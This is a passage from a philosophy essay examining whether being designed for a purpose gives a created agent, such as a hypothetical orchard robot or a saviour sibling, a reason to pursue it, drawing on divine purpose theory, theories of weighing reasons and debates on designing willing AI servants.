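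In Poettcker's theory, God is good, God's purpose is good, and the purpose suits human beings so well that it brings them lasting satisfaction. These claims could explain why people should fulfil the purpose, whatever we think of his view of value. Someone who accepts the theory could therefore doubt that God's intention is a reason in itself.

### Attoe and imaginary makers

In *Why the divine purpose theory fails*, Aribiah Attoe (2021) challenges the idea that we can assess purpose theory without believing in God. He argues that if we can't take God's existence seriously, a theory of meaning built on it is wishful thinking. According to Metz (2021) in *The meanings of God*, Attoe holds that imaginary cases are informative only when they tell us about realistic possibilities. On this view, it is useful to know what would happen if you pulled the trigger of a loaded gun, but not what would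 happen if a rainbow-coloured unicorn did something.

Metz replies with two cases. In the first, a device stops you from ever feeling the worst pains and warns you of serious danger with a noticeable tickle instead. You would be better off with it, and we can know this even if nobody could ever build one. In the second, intelligent Martians come out from under the surface of their planet to greet us. It would be wrong to use them for crossbow practice, and thinking about why helps us see that being human isn't the only thing that makes someone matter morally. If we can learn about happiness and moral status this way, we can probably learn about meaning too. The same reasoning supports using orchard robots as an example.

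Attoe also objects that purpose theory neglects the many ways to live meaningfully without God. This counts against the claim that only God's purpose makes a life meaningful, but not against the Intended Purpose Thesis, which allows for any number of reasons that have nothing to do with makers. He also says that doing God's bidding would be valuable only as a means to something outside the life itself. This objection does carry over to reasons, because if a reason depends only on what the work would achieve, the passer-by with a bucket has it too.

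### A purpose that fits

Affolter connects the maker's purpose more closely to the agent. He thinks Metz misunderstands the sort of purpose that matters for meaning by treating it as something God would like you to do. For Affolter, even being designed for an end and perfectly suited to it isn't enough. He adapts Nozick's idea that a goal could make sense of everything in a person's life. Once you had discovered this goal, you couldn't imagine explaining the different parts of that life without mentioning it. Affolter argues that a timeless God could assign such a purpose.

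Suppose a woman grew up on ferries, sleeps badly, can hear a failing engine through two decks and dislikes small talk. At forty she becomes a night engineer on a ferry, and her whole life seems to make sense. Perhaps God intended this for her from the start. But even if nobody had intended anything, her history and temperament would explain just as well why the job suits her.

In his reply, *God's purpose as irrelevant to life's meaning*, Metz (2007) questions whether a life needs this sort of purpose to be meaningful. He also denies that a God without parts or duration could be the source of such purpose, and argues that a purely physical world could be. If he is right about the physical world, this account of purpose does not require a maker, even though it began with God.

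Metz himself later used the idea of fit in another, more tentative answer to Salles. Perhaps a person's purpose is part of her identity, so that the girl God made to be a human rights lawyer wouldn't have existed if God had wanted a pianist. She then couldn't complain that God had restricted her choices, just as you can't complain that you weren't born in another century, since anyone born then would have been somebody else. She could still object to the purpose itself if it was cruel, but not to having been given it.

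I don't find this convincing. Suppose the workshop builds the orchard robot exactly as before, on the same day and from the same steel, but labels the drawings "vineyard" instead of "orchard". That seems to be the same robot with a different purpose. Likewise, if the saviour sibling's parents had conceived her at the same moment, from the same egg and sperm, because they wanted a violinist, she would surely have been the same girl. An agent's talents may be an important part of who it is, but its maker's plans for them don't seem to be.

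### What carries over to reasons

Suppose a good God made Ruth to comfort the dying. She is patient and calm, and she finds the work absorbing. She has plenty of reason to do this work, and we can ask where that reason comes from by changing one detail of the case at a time.

The worth of the purpose matters a great deal, because she would have little or no reason to count pebbles if God had made her for that instead of comforting the dying. Her fit with the purpose matters too. If illness caused her to faint, leaving her patients more frightened than before, comforting the dying would be as worthwhile as ever, but she would have much less reason to attempt it. The goodness of her maker seems to matter less. Suppose a demon had made her with the same gifts to win a bet that she would spend her life in a hospice. Her patients would need her just as much, and she would hardly have a reason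 to abandon them to make the demon lose.

Lastly, suppose nobody made Ruth for anything and she has her gifts by luck. She still has them, and the dying still need comfort, so she seems to have lost little, if any, of her reason to go to the hospice.

A defender may say that she has lost the chance to take part in God's plan. This suggestion has some force, because you can't take part in a plan that nobody has. Sharing in just anybody's project wouldn't be valuable, but if sharing in the projects of someone wise and good is, then God's intention is necessary for that value.

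But Ruth could share in the project without having been *made* for it. Suppose God created her with no particular purpose in mind and invites her to join today. She could take part as fully as if God had planned it before she was born. The invitation would also be a request, and requests may give us reasons that unspoken intentions don't. Metz defends God against Baier by imagining that God asks politely and respectfully, so in his example too, the reason might come from the request rather than the original intention.

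It could still matter to Ruth that God had her in mind from the beginning. She might feel less alone, as a child may when she learns how much her parents wanted her, and this could well add to the meaning of her life. But you can be glad that someone wanted you without having a reason to do what they wanted you for.

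## How a reason from design combines with other reasons

Suppose the orchard robot has some reason to tend the trees because the workshop intended it to. Call this the design reason. Whether the robot should tend the trees also depends on other considerations, which can count against tending them or affect the choice in other ways.

### How considerations affect each other

In the simplest case, another reason outweighs the reason from design. If a child falls into the irrigation pond, the robot should drop its shears and pull her out. It still has the design reason, but the child's life matters far more.

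Enablers and disablers affect whether some other fact is a reason. Jonathan Dancy gives an example in 3:16 AM's *Ethics Without Principles*. Detectives find a gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to think he did it. The fact that the gun doesn't look planted isn't further evidence against him, but if it had looked planted, finding it there would have been a reason to think him innocent.

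In the orchard, a broken branch is a reason to prune a pear tree only if the tree is alive. Its being alive is an enabler, and its death would be a disabler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these to an on/off switch, and compares facts that strengthen or weaken a reason to a dimmer. A wilting sapling gives the robot more reason to fetch water if nobody else is near enough to help, so the lack of other helpers is an amplifier. The robot may have less reason to help a gardener get his cart out of a ditch if he drove it in for a bet, in which case his recklessness is an attenuator.

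Joseph Raz added exclusion to these. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Suppose the robot has promised the foreman to decide where to start pruning only by the state of the trees. If it started beside the shed, it could listen to a geometry lecture through the window. The promise is a reason not to start there *for the sake of the lecture*. It isn't a reason against starting there at all, since the trees by the shed may be in the worst state, and it doesn't make the lecture any less enjoyable. Because an exclusionary reason doesn't change the weights of the other reasons, the robot could be right to act against the balance of its reasons. Raz thought this an attractive feature of his theory, but several critics regard it as a defect.

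Daniel Whiting doubts that there are any exclusionary reasons. He agrees that you can have a reason not to do something, but denies that you can refrain, for a reason, from acting on some particular reason. Sophie Keeling replies that we have as much control over which reasons we act for as over our beliefs, and we criticise each other's beliefs as irrational.

Raz thought that orders from a legitimate authority exclude other reasons too. When the workshop tells the robot to prune the plum trees in summer to avoid silver leaf, the robot should follow the instruction instead of adding it to its own estimate of the risk. The workshop has already taken the risk into account, so adding the two would count it twice. But an order might not exclude every other reason. *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* explains Dancy's view that "Obey your superior" sometimes rules out disobedience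 and sometimes has to compete with other reasons, because your superior may be drunk or may ask you to do something despicable.

The Intended Purpose Thesis doesn't imply that the design reason excludes other reasons, so the robot may still weigh geometry against pruning. The view that a made agent should disregard its other interests requires a much stronger claim.

### Wicked purposes and regret

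When a poisoner builds a robot to kill trees, the harm might outweigh the design reason, disable it, or reverse it. Dancy says that a person's enjoyment of an activity is usually a reason to help him do it, but if he enjoys humiliating people, his enjoyment is a reason not to help. Similarly, the poisoner's intention might count against poisoning the trees, because nobody should help a wicked plan succeed. Some philosophers doubt Dancy's example, and could say that only innocent enjoyment was ever a reason to help, so no reason has been reversed.

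John McDowell suggests that a moral requirement can *silence* the reasons against it, so that they disappear altogether. He thinks a virtuous person isn't even tempted by what virtue forbids. If eating a third doughnut would be gluttonous, she has no reason to eat it, however delicious it is. A defender of the thesis could say that moral requirements silence design reasons in the same way. That sounds right for the poisoner, but less so for close cases. Suppose the robot's usual spray would do slightly more harm to a neighbour's beans than good to the trees. The reasons against spraying only slightly outweigh the reasons for it, but if they silence those reasons, the robot has no reason to spray at all. This result is odd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes.

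The robot's feelings might settle whether the design reason was outweighed or disabled. If the robot leaves the orchard for a season to repair a sea wall, it may reasonably regret the lost apples. But even slight regret about letting the poisoner down would be as out of place as an explanation to him, which suggests that in his case the design reason was disabled.

Still, regret is an unreliable guide to reasons. You can have some reason to order the salad, order the soup instead, and feel no regret. Conversely, Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel terrible, though he may have had no reason to drive differently. Guilt is even less help, because it is appropriate when someone has done wrong, and a robot that rightly spares the trees hasn't. A workshop could also build a robot to feel guilty whenever it passed an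 unpruned tree. So we have to ask whether the feeling would be appropriate, which is hard to judge without first deciding whether there was a reason.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the robot can spend the year tending the orchard or teaching geometry at the village school. The weights here are made up for illustration. The value of the fruit counts 6 in favor of tending, and the workshop's interest in having the work done counts 3. The design reason, if it is a separate reason, adds 2. Teaching counts 10.

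| | Basic version | Design reason already counted |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fruit | 6 | 6 |
| Workshop's interest | 3 | 3 |
| Design reason | 2 | 0 |
| **Total for tending** | **11** | **9** |
| **Total for teaching** | **10** | **10** |

If the basic version is true, the robot should tend the orchard, by 11 to 10. The other column shows a derivative version, on which the workshop's intention matters only because the fruit is valuable and the workshop has an interest in it. We have already counted both of those, so adding another 2 for the design reason would count them twice. Without that 2, the robot should teach, by 10 to 9.

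Adding 2 can be correct on a derivative version. Suppose the workshop's intention matters because the robot owes the workshop gratitude. Gratitude isn't on the list yet, so we could add it once, and if it counted 2, the total would again be 11. So before adding a weight for a purpose, we have to ask what makes the purpose matter and whether that is already on the list.

Suppose the lightning-made duplicate faces the same choice in the same orchard, and that the fruit and the workshop's interest count as much in its case. On the basic version, its total for tending is 9, so it should go and teach while the original stays behind. Anyone who finds it incredible that the two robots should do different things has a reason to doubt that the design reason weighs 2. But it could still weigh something, because if it weighed half a point, both robots should teach.

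If blight has killed the trees and the workshop has closed, the fruit's value and the workshop's interest no longer count in favour of tending. The robot then has no reason to tend the trees on the derivative version, but it still has a weak one, of weight 2, on the basic version. It should still teach rather than prune, and if the wear on its arm from an hour of pruning counts 3 against the work, it shouldn't prune even when the school is closed. The design reason decides the matter only if the alternatives are worth less than 2. Even then, if the reason has only justifying weight, the robot may prune the dead trees but doesn't have to.

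### When the robot isn't sure

The robot may not know whether the basic version is true. It could treat this as people treat uncertainty about the weather, and weight each possibility by its credence, or degree of confidence, in it. Let *c* be its credence in the basic version. If the version is true, tending counts 11, and if not, 9, so the expected total is

11*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 + 2*c*.

With a credence of 0.25, tending the trees has an expected total of 9.5, so the robot should teach. With a credence of 0.6, that total rises to 10.2, so the robot should tend the trees. The two options have equal expected totals at a credence of 0.5.

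In this example, the robot would get the same answer by acting on whichever version it thinks more likely. The two methods would give different answers if teaching counted for 9.5. At a credence of 0.3, the robot thinks the basic version is probably false, and if it is false, teaching outweighs tending by 9.5 to 9. But the expected total for tending is 9.6, so the robot should tend. Similarly, it can make sense to take an umbrella when it probably won't rain, because getting soaked would be worse than carrying it for nothing.

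William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the use of expected values for moral uncertainty in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), at least for theories whose verdicts we can compare. The main difficulty is whether we can compare them. In the example, both versions seem to agree about the fruit, the workshop's interest and the school, but they may agree only about how much these matter relative to one another, which isn't enough to fix a common scale. Perhaps everything matters twice as much on the basic version as we assumed. The totals on that version would then be 22 for tending and 20 for teaching, in the same ratio as before. At a credence of 0.4 in the basic version, the original numbers favoured teaching, by 10 to 9.8, but the doubled numbers favour tending, by 14.2 to 14. Nothing in the two versions determines which scale is right. The problem gets worse if we compare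 whole moral theories, such as utilitarianism and a theory on which God's purposes come first, because they may not agree about anything we could use as a common unit.

Extreme theories cause trouble even with an agreed scale. Suppose the robot has read a fanatical pamphlet that gives the design reason a weight of 1,000. If its credence in the pamphlet is above one in a thousand, and it otherwise thinks the design reason weighs nothing, it should tend the trees. A theory could then dominate the robot's choices merely because it assigns an enormous weight. One could cap the weight any theory may assign, but the cap would need a justification.

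Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject the comparison with the weather. They think that what you should do depends on what actually matters morally, and that being unsure about morality doesn't change this in the way that being unsure about rain changes whether to take an umbrella. Their objection has some merit, since a robot that prunes because it is 60% confident in a philosophical thesis doesn't seem to care much about the trees or the workshop. But the robot has to do something while it is unsure, and it is hard to see how it could act on the correct view without knowing which one that is.

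### If the weights don't add up

So far we have added the weights together. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* starts with a case where this works. You can reach a cinema and a restaurant only by crossing a bridge with a $25 toll. Suppose the film gives you a reason of strength 20 to cross, the restaurant gives you one of strength 15, and the toll gives you one of strength 25 not to. Neither outing alone is worth the toll, but together they are, by 35 to 25. Now suppose the only screening and the only dinner sitting are at the same time. You still have two reasons to cross, but together they make no stronger a case for crossing than the film alone, because you can't go to both.

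Two reasons together can be weaker than one of them alone. In an example from John Horty that Nair discusses, heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain. But rain makes running in hot weather less unpleasant, so you may have less reason to stay in on a hot, wet day than on a hot, dry one.

The orchard example may have a similar flaw. We counted 6 for the fruit and 3 for the workshop's interest. If the workshop is interested only in eating the fruit, we may have counted part of the fruit's value twice. If the 6 already included all of the 3, tending gets 8 on the basic version and 6 on the derivative one, and the robot should teach on both versions.

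Nair suggests that only non-derivative reasons add up. Heat and rain are derivative reasons not to run, because they matter through something else, such as discomfort. This gives the right result for the run but makes the first bridge case harder to explain. The film is a non-derivative reason to watch it and the restaurant is a non-derivative reason to eat there, so they don't both support any single act non-derivatively. The orchard raises the same problem. On the basic version, the design reason may directly support tending, while the fruit is a reason to tend only because tending produces it. We therefore need a rule for combining derivative and non-derivative reasons, and Nair doesn't claim to have a complete one.

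Chris Tucker is more confident about adding. His *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022) defends the image of a scale against worries about context and combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that reasons add up as long as they are fundamental, they don't overlap, and we hold the enablers, disablers, amplifiers and attenuators fixed. They must also be reasons for complete options, such as a whole plan for the day, not just part of one. Adding 2 for the design reason would then be legitimate if the weights of 6 and 3 already reflect the context and the design reason is fundamental. The basic and derivative versions disagree about whether it is fundamental.

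One can also reject the idea that the parts come first. Brown (2014), in *The composition of reasons*, argues that several reasons combine by forming a larger reason, whose weight is their combined weight. On this view, we can compare the strength of the whole case for tending with and without the workshop's intention, and we needn't assume that the difference is always 2.

The numbers also need a basis. Nair notes that if every reason has a number, any two reasons are comparable, which many philosophers deny. A later paper, *"Adding Up" Reasons* (Nair 2021), argues that theories which explain reasons in terms of something else can use tools from probability theory to say how strong a reason is and how strengths combine. Theories that take reasons as basic can so far answer only one of these two questions, though Nair is hopeful about the other. This is a problem for a defender who says that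 nothing further explains the design reason, because that defender will find it hard to say why it should weigh 2 and not 1 or 20.

If we can only rank the options, we can still say that the workshop's intention might make the difference when the case for tending is nearly as strong as the case for teaching, but not if the intention matters only through things we have already taken into account. The conclusion about the dead trees also still holds, because only one reason is left and there is nothing to add. But we can't do the calculations with credences, because a ranking can't be multiplied by 0.25. At best, if the robot thinks tending and teaching are otherwise exactly equal, it might tend the trees in case the basic version is true, since it has nothing to lose. Even this assumes that no rival view counts against doing what one's makers intended.

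### Other makers, promises and the robot's own ends

Suppose two partners built the robot. One meant it to grow red apples and the other meant it to graft green ones onto every tree, and each intention gives the robot a reason of weight 2. If the two crops are equally good, the reasons cancel out and the robot may grow either. It could also graft half the trees, but compromise isn't always sensible. If one partner wanted the trees to flourish and the other wanted them to die, half-killing them would satisfy neither partner. The two design reasons would still cancel out, and the robot would have more reason to help the trees flourish because their fruit is valuable.

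Suppose a third partner also wanted red apples. Simple addition would then favor red by 4 to 2. That may look fair, but simple addition can't be right, because a workshop with a hundred partners who all agreed would give its robot a design reason of weight 200, enough to outweigh the fruit, the school and much else. A defender could say that people who share a plan have a single intention between them, so red and green would each count 2 again, however many partners were on each side. She would then have to say whether a larger group's plan deserves more weight.

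A promise may conflict with the purpose in a different way. Suppose the robot has promised to mend a neighbour's fence on Saturday, which turns out to be an ideal day for pruning. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer 2023) explains Raz's view that some obligations are *protected* reasons, which combine a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason. Having promised, the robot isn't supposed to reopen the question on Saturday morning just because it would rather do something else, or because pruning would be slightly more useful. If the promise excludes the design reason, the robot should mend the fence even if the promise counts 1.5 and the design reason 2. If we only compared those weights, the robot should break its promise, other things being equal.

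Other reasons can still defeat a promise. Heuer points out that an elderly relative's urgent need for help can defeat your promise to meet a friend for lunch, even if you aren't obliged to help. Likewise, the robot should leave the fence if a tree is about to fall on someone. Whether a promise excludes a design reason also depends on what was promised. If the robot told the neighbour, "I'll come unless the trees need me," the promise didn't exclude its reason to look after the trees. Finally, the neighbour can release the robot from its promise, but if its makers are dead, there may be nobody who can release it from its purpose. That would be a good reason not to give a purpose the same protection as a promise.

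The purpose might also conflict with the robot's own considered ends, those it still endorses after careful thought. Suppose it has decided to devote itself to geometry. If that project has a weight of 10, we can add up the reasons as before. But the robot's decision may do more than add weight to one side. Perhaps respect for an agent who can run its own life means that other people's plans for that life have little or no requiring weight, even when they would improve it, in which case the robot would be free to leave.

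The case is less clear if the workshop shaped what the robot wants. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating AI systems that willingly serve us, by choosing their desires to suit our interests, would impair their autonomy, and that this is a pro tanto reason against creating them. Such an agent could still have a reason to do what it wants. If your parents pushed you into playing the cello, you may now have an excellent reason to play because you love it. Likewise, a robot built to love trees may have a reason to act on that love. The workshop's intention explains why the robot loves trees, but that doesn't make the intention an additional reason.

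There may be no single scale for weighing the robot's purpose against its own ends. Normative pluralists think that morality, prudence and perhaps other points of view each have some authority, and that none takes priority when they conflict. The robot might then have more reason to stay from one point of view and more reason to leave from another, with no answer about what it should do overall. But pluralism makes it more important for a defender of the thesis to say what kind of reason the design reason is. If it is a reason only from the point of view of the makers' plans, the robot may reasonably ask why that point of view has any authority over it.

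## What follows for artefacts and created agents

We can ask three separate questions about an agent that someone makes for a purpose: whether it is permissible to make it, whether pursuing the purpose is good for it, and whether it has a reason to pursue the purpose. For example, a couple might have a son partly so that he'll work in the family quarry. They may do nothing wrong in having him, even though the dust will be bad for his lungs, and he may still have a good reason to work there because the village has no other jobs. Most of the writing on artificial servants is about permissibility and the servants' welfare, and readers can easily mistake a conclusion about either of these for a conclusion about reasons.

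### Tools and working animals

The three questions are easy to answer for a pruning hook. The smith did nothing wrong in making it, and nothing is good or bad for it, since rust matters only to the gardener. It has a function, but only people have reasons to use it or keep it sharp.

Animals are a harder case because things can go well or badly for them. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Steve Petersen, 2007) discusses retrievers, which breeders have selected over generations for fetching. The dogs obviously enjoy it. Petersen thinks there is nothing wrong with having a retriever fetch things for you, and that if anything it would be wrong to stop the dog from fetching.

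A dog bred to fetch may not be able to ask itself whether a duck is worth swimming for, in which case it perhaps has no reasons at all. If it does have a reason to fetch, that reason seems to come entirely from its enjoyment of fetching. A mongrel that loves fetching would have the same reason, though nobody bred it for anything, and a pedigree retriever that hates water and is bored by ducks would have none.

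Petersen then imagines a retriever as intelligent as a person that still loves fetching. He sees no obvious wrong in letting it fetch. People would find such a life dull because they don't share the desire. If the dog asked whether it had a reason to fetch, it could answer that fetching is enormous fun. As with a robot built to love trees, learning what the dog's makers had wanted wouldn't seem to give it another reason.

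If reasons depend on desires, a breeder can give an animal a reason to do something dreadful by building in a desire to do it. Petersen mentions an animal from Douglas Adams's comic novels that wants people to eat it and is clever enough to say so. On this view, the animal has a reason to offer itself as food. But being eaten isn't good for it, and Petersen thinks creating such an animal is probably impermissible. So the animal could have a reason to fulfil its purpose even if its breeders were wrong to create it.

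### A child conceived to save her brother

The brother of a saviour sibling may need only blood from her umbilical cord, which doctors can collect when she is born. If that cures him, she has served her parents' purpose before she can act for any reason, and the Intended Purpose Thesis implies nothing about what she should do later. So suppose that when she is sixteen, he falls ill again and needs bone marrow.

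A girl conceived to be a donor for her sick brother surely has a reason to donate. He is her brother, he may die, and the operation would cause her some pain and keep her in bed for a few days. But suppose she has an older sister who was conceived by accident and matches him just as well. Both sisters love him and are willing to donate, and the operation would be equally unpleasant for each. The basic version of the thesis, that being made for a purpose gives an agent a reason to pursue it, implies that the younger sister has slightly more reason to donate, because her parents had her for that purpose. Most people would think it cruel to tell her so, and fairer to choose between the sisters by tossing a coin.

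This is close to the most favourable case for the thesis, with a worthwhile purpose, decent makers and someone for comparison who differs mainly in her origin. A defender can say that we are reacting to the cruelty of the remark and not to its falsity, or that the younger sister has a reason so slight that fairness outweighs it. Either reply might be right, but if her origin doesn't break a tie between two willing donors, it's hard to think of a decision in which it would matter.

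Whether the parents were right to conceive her is a separate question. Metz's answer to Baier suggests that it was permissible to have her partly as a means, so long as she wasn't *merely* a means to them, and that it would count in their favour if they would have loved her just as much had she not been a match. Bales describes a contrasting case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple plan to have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Kavka thinks this would be wrong even if the child would be better off as a slave than never existing, and Bales agrees.

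He explains the wrong with Smolkin's idea that you wrong someone by creating them if doing so gives them a life without some of the central goods a person needs to flourish. Autonomy is one of these goods. Parents who bring up a saviour sibling like any other child don't deprive her of it, but parents who kept her at home as a supply of spare parts would.

The operation doesn't benefit her physically, but keeping her brother alive may be one of the best things that ever happens to her. Her parents' plan doesn't affect whether donating is good for her.

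### Whether an artificial system can have reasons

An artificial agent can have a reason to do what someone built it to do only if it can have reasons at all. Sandis asks whether robots can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. He thinks this matters because, if machines are going to make important decisions for us, we will want them to make those decisions for reasons.

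To respond to reasons, a machine would have to treat a fact as counting for or against something, and be able to conclude that it didn't count after all. An irrigation system can respond at the right times without doing either.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa considers a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to look for help. This makes sense as a way of getting people to seek help early, but Popa attributes that goal to the designers rather than the program.

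Popa allows that such a program might have what Barandiaran and colleagues call minimal agency. A system has minimal agency if it is distinct from its surroundings, acts in them by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. The program may set itself smaller goals, but these serve a larger goal that comes from the people who designed and approved the system, and Popa concludes that the larger goal is theirs. Only more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue goals of their own.

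If that is true of all artificial systems, the thesis doesn't apply to any of them, and the mental health program would be more like the pruning hook than the sixteen-year-old. But a goal can come from someone else and still be yours. Children get many of their goals from their parents, and nobody thinks that a woman who learned to love chess from her father is pursuing *his* goal when she plays.

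In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen argues against Steve Torrance, who, on Petersen's reading, holds that a thing whose purposes come from a designer can't have the kind of purpose that makes someone a person. Petersen replies that human beings then wouldn't be people if it turned out that God had designed us. It would be very odd if our moral standing depended on that. He thinks a thing can get a function "for itself" by being designed by another intelligence.

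Petersen seems right that a designed goal can still be the agent's own, though this leaves open whether any existing machine has goals of its own. Popa could accept his point and still be right about the mental health program. A function "for itself" doesn't imply a reason either. A retriever may have such a function, but we still had to ask what gave it any reason to fetch.

If a goal's origin doesn't settle whose it is, we need another test. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests deciding whether an AI system has free will by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. He says we needn't look for a mysterious property or check whether its algorithms are unpredictable. The same approach could help us decide whether a system acts for reasons. If the best explanation of what it does is that it considered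 the arguments and found one of them stronger, we have some grounds for saying that it does.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher threshold, because he wants to know when a system would have an ethics of its own. He lists three capacities:

- *moral reasoning*, which includes working out principles as well as applying them;
- *moral intentionality*, which is intending to do what is right by principles the system has worked out for itself;
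- *moral reflection*, which is examining those principles and revising them if they turn out to be inconsistent.

Lu compares two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers attributed its success to enormous calculating power and rules that people had written for it. AlphaGo, which later defeated the best players of the board game Go, found moves that professionals then studied and copied. Lu thinks this makes it reasonable to say that AlphaGo has some understanding of Go, and that we could similarly have good reason to credit a machine with moral views of its own.

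Lu denies that current language models meet his conditions. He says they produce moral sentences by predicting the next word and don't derive their own principles. This argument is less convincing than the conditions themselves. He also says that AlphaGo picks its moves by calculating the chance of winning, but he doesn't think this rules out understanding. So describing how a system produces its answers can't be enough to show that a language model doesn't reason. We would have to look at what the model can do, such as whether it can detect that two of its principles conflict and give one up.

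None of Lu's conditions mentions consciousness, and he leaves open whether a machine would need it to be a full moral agent. If consciousness isn't necessary for having reasons, a system could have reasons even though nothing was good or bad for it. Such a machine could properly ask whether to tend an orchard, but nobody could harm it by making it do so. The retriever, by contrast, may have a welfare but no reasons.

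Lu doesn't claim that our ordinary concept of morality already extends to machines. Our concept of a reason may not already extend to them, since people developed it for talking to each other. How far to extend it may then be partly our decision, though not an arbitrary one. If a machine asked what counted in favour of pruning, understood the answer and changed its plans, we could refuse to call the answer a reason, but we would soon need another word for it. Calling it a reason wouldn't settle which facts are reasons for the machine, or whether its makers' intention is one of them.

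### The Person-o-Matic

Suppose some artificial agents have reasons and matter morally, as people do. Petersen defends making them to serve us, provided they want to serve. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make any kind of person, from flesh or metal, at the push of a button, and he asks which buttons it would be wrong to press.

1. One button combines a couple's DNA and produces an ordinary baby. The child is like any other, and the method isn't very different from using a laboratory and a surrogate mother. The next button makes a robot with interests like ours, and Petersen doesn't think metal makes a moral difference.
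2. Other buttons make people who are immune to the attractions of tobacco or who take unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents already try hard to produce such tastes by bringing their children up well.
3. Another makes a person who likes nothing better than making other people happy.
4. The last buttons make people who are thrilled by clean laundry, safe driving or a well-run sewer.

Those who object to the later buttons often say that the resulting people wouldn't be free. Petersen replies that natural selection might one day produce people with the same tastes. We wouldn't call them unfree, and it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of such a person now. If the duplicate weren't free, freedom would depend on how someone came to exist, even between otherwise identical people.

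Petersen's case reverses that of the robot in the scrapyard. We took away the robot's maker and asked whether it lost a reason, whereas Petersen adds a maker and asks whether the person loses any freedom. If you agree with him that a maker's plan takes nothing away from someone who loves laundry, you may also suspect that it gives her no extra reason to do it.

In his earlier article, Petersen distinguishes such service from slavery, which he takes to involve forcing people to work against their will. He also excludes altering the desires of someone who already exists, which he thinks is clearly wrong. He offers followers of Kant a dilemma. Either the laundry robot is capable of autonomy, in which case we respect it by letting it pursue its own ends, or it isn't, in which case we can no more wrong it than we can wrong a washing machine. But this shows at most that we may let the robot do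 the laundry once it exists, which leaves open whether we should have made it.

Petersen's defence rests entirely on the robot's implanted desire, not on its maker's intention. He says that if a laundry robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it continue. He also says that if nudity came into fashion and left the robot nothing to wash, we ought to dirty some clothes for it. Since the makers built the robot to get clothes clean, dirtying them makes sense only as a kindness to a robot that loves washing, not as a way to respect the makers' intention. So even if his defence succeeds, it doesn't support the basic version of the thesis.

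### Whether serving would be good for the servant

It might be permissible to create a robot that spends its life doing laundry, but that life might still not be a very good one. *Is it good for them too?* (Petersen, 2016) considers a similar worry about intelligent robots built as sexual partners. Petersen tests the worry against three theories of well-being, and his answers also apply to the laundry robot.

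If well-being consists in pleasure, what is good for the robot depends on what it enjoys. Cats enjoy catnip and people don't, so folding sheets may not be dreary for a robot even though it would be dreary for us.

If well-being consists in getting what you want, pleasure isn't enough. A heroin addict with a reliable supply may have plenty of pleasure and still wish he had done more with his life. But a robot needn't have any such wish. It could want above all to see clean sheets, and get what it wanted every day.

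The hardest theory for Petersen says that some things are good for us whether or not we want them. Ebenezer Scrooge wanted money and got it, but his life still went badly. If every person needs friendship or intellectual activity to live well, a robot that only folds sheets is missing something important. Petersen suggests that its makers could give it an interest in these things as well as in laundry, so that it would turn to Shakespeare when it tired of folding. This is reasonable, but it makes the robot less useful, and a laundry company might not want to pay for it.

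Petersen also doubts that a robot with a rather empty life could complain about its makers. If they had pressed the button for a sculptor instead, they would have made somebody else. He admits that this style of argument has strange results. The miller's daughter could say that she did her firstborn no wrong by promising him to Rumpelstiltskin, since without the promise she would never have married the king and had that child. Petersen therefore concedes that it may be wrong to make the launderer *instead of* the sculptor, but he thinks we may make both. If it were wrong to add a worthwhile life whenever better ones were possible, only people who could expect to give their children the very best lives would be allowed to have any.

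Bales rejects the principle that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. Suppose that while a woman is away from the table, her husband changes her order to something he considers healthier. She may end up no worse off, but he shouldn't have done it.

If doing laundry is good for the robot, it has a prudential reason to do laundry, whatever we decide about the makers. It would have that reason even if it had come into existence by chance with the same tastes, and it would lose the reason if the work began to make it miserable, even if its makers' purpose hadn't changed.

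### Objections to making willing servants

Bartek Chomanski (2019), in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, objects to making obedient servants with human-level intelligence, however strong the case for them. He grants that making them could sometimes do more good than harm, and that they could be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy. His objection is that their makers inevitably show something like the vice of manipulativeness, an excessive readiness to steer how others live.

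Parents who fill the house with music so that their children will love it may show the same vice, though presumably to a lesser degree. They leave their children many other things to love, and they usually play the music partly for the children's sake.

This argument depends on the makers' intention, which it treats as grounds for criticising them. If lightning had produced the same servant, nobody would have shown a vice. But the objection doesn't settle what the servant should do. Like the cellist whose parents pushed her into playing, the servant can resent how it acquired its desire and still have a good reason to act on it.

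According to Bales, Maciej Musiał also focuses on intention, arguing in a 2017 article that an artificial person's autonomy would suffer merely because somebody had deliberately chosen its desires before it existed. This would be true even if its makers cared only about its happiness, and it would be true of us if a god had chosen our desires. Bales finds this hard to believe. He suspects that a maker can leave an agent's autonomy intact by choosing its goals for the sake of the agent's flourishing and giving it plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue them.

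Bales has a narrower target, servants who are about as clever as we are and want nothing except to serve. They enjoy it, never do anything wrong, could leave whenever they liked, and have had these desires from the start. He thinks making them would still impair their autonomy, and he gives one argument from what they want and another from how they came to want it.

Such a servant vacuums because somebody wants a clean room and cooks because somebody wants to eat, so all its desires derive from other people's. Bales compares it to the deferential wife described by Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Even she presumably has a few wishes of her own, but the servant has none. This argument depends on the desire implanted in the servant rather than on its having been made for a purpose, since a servant created by lightning with the same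 desire would be just as deferential.

The argument from history starts with a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more easy-going, so the dean has her hypnotised until her mind is like Ann's in the relevant ways. Ann seems to run her own life while Beth doesn't, and the difference must lie in how each came to be that way.

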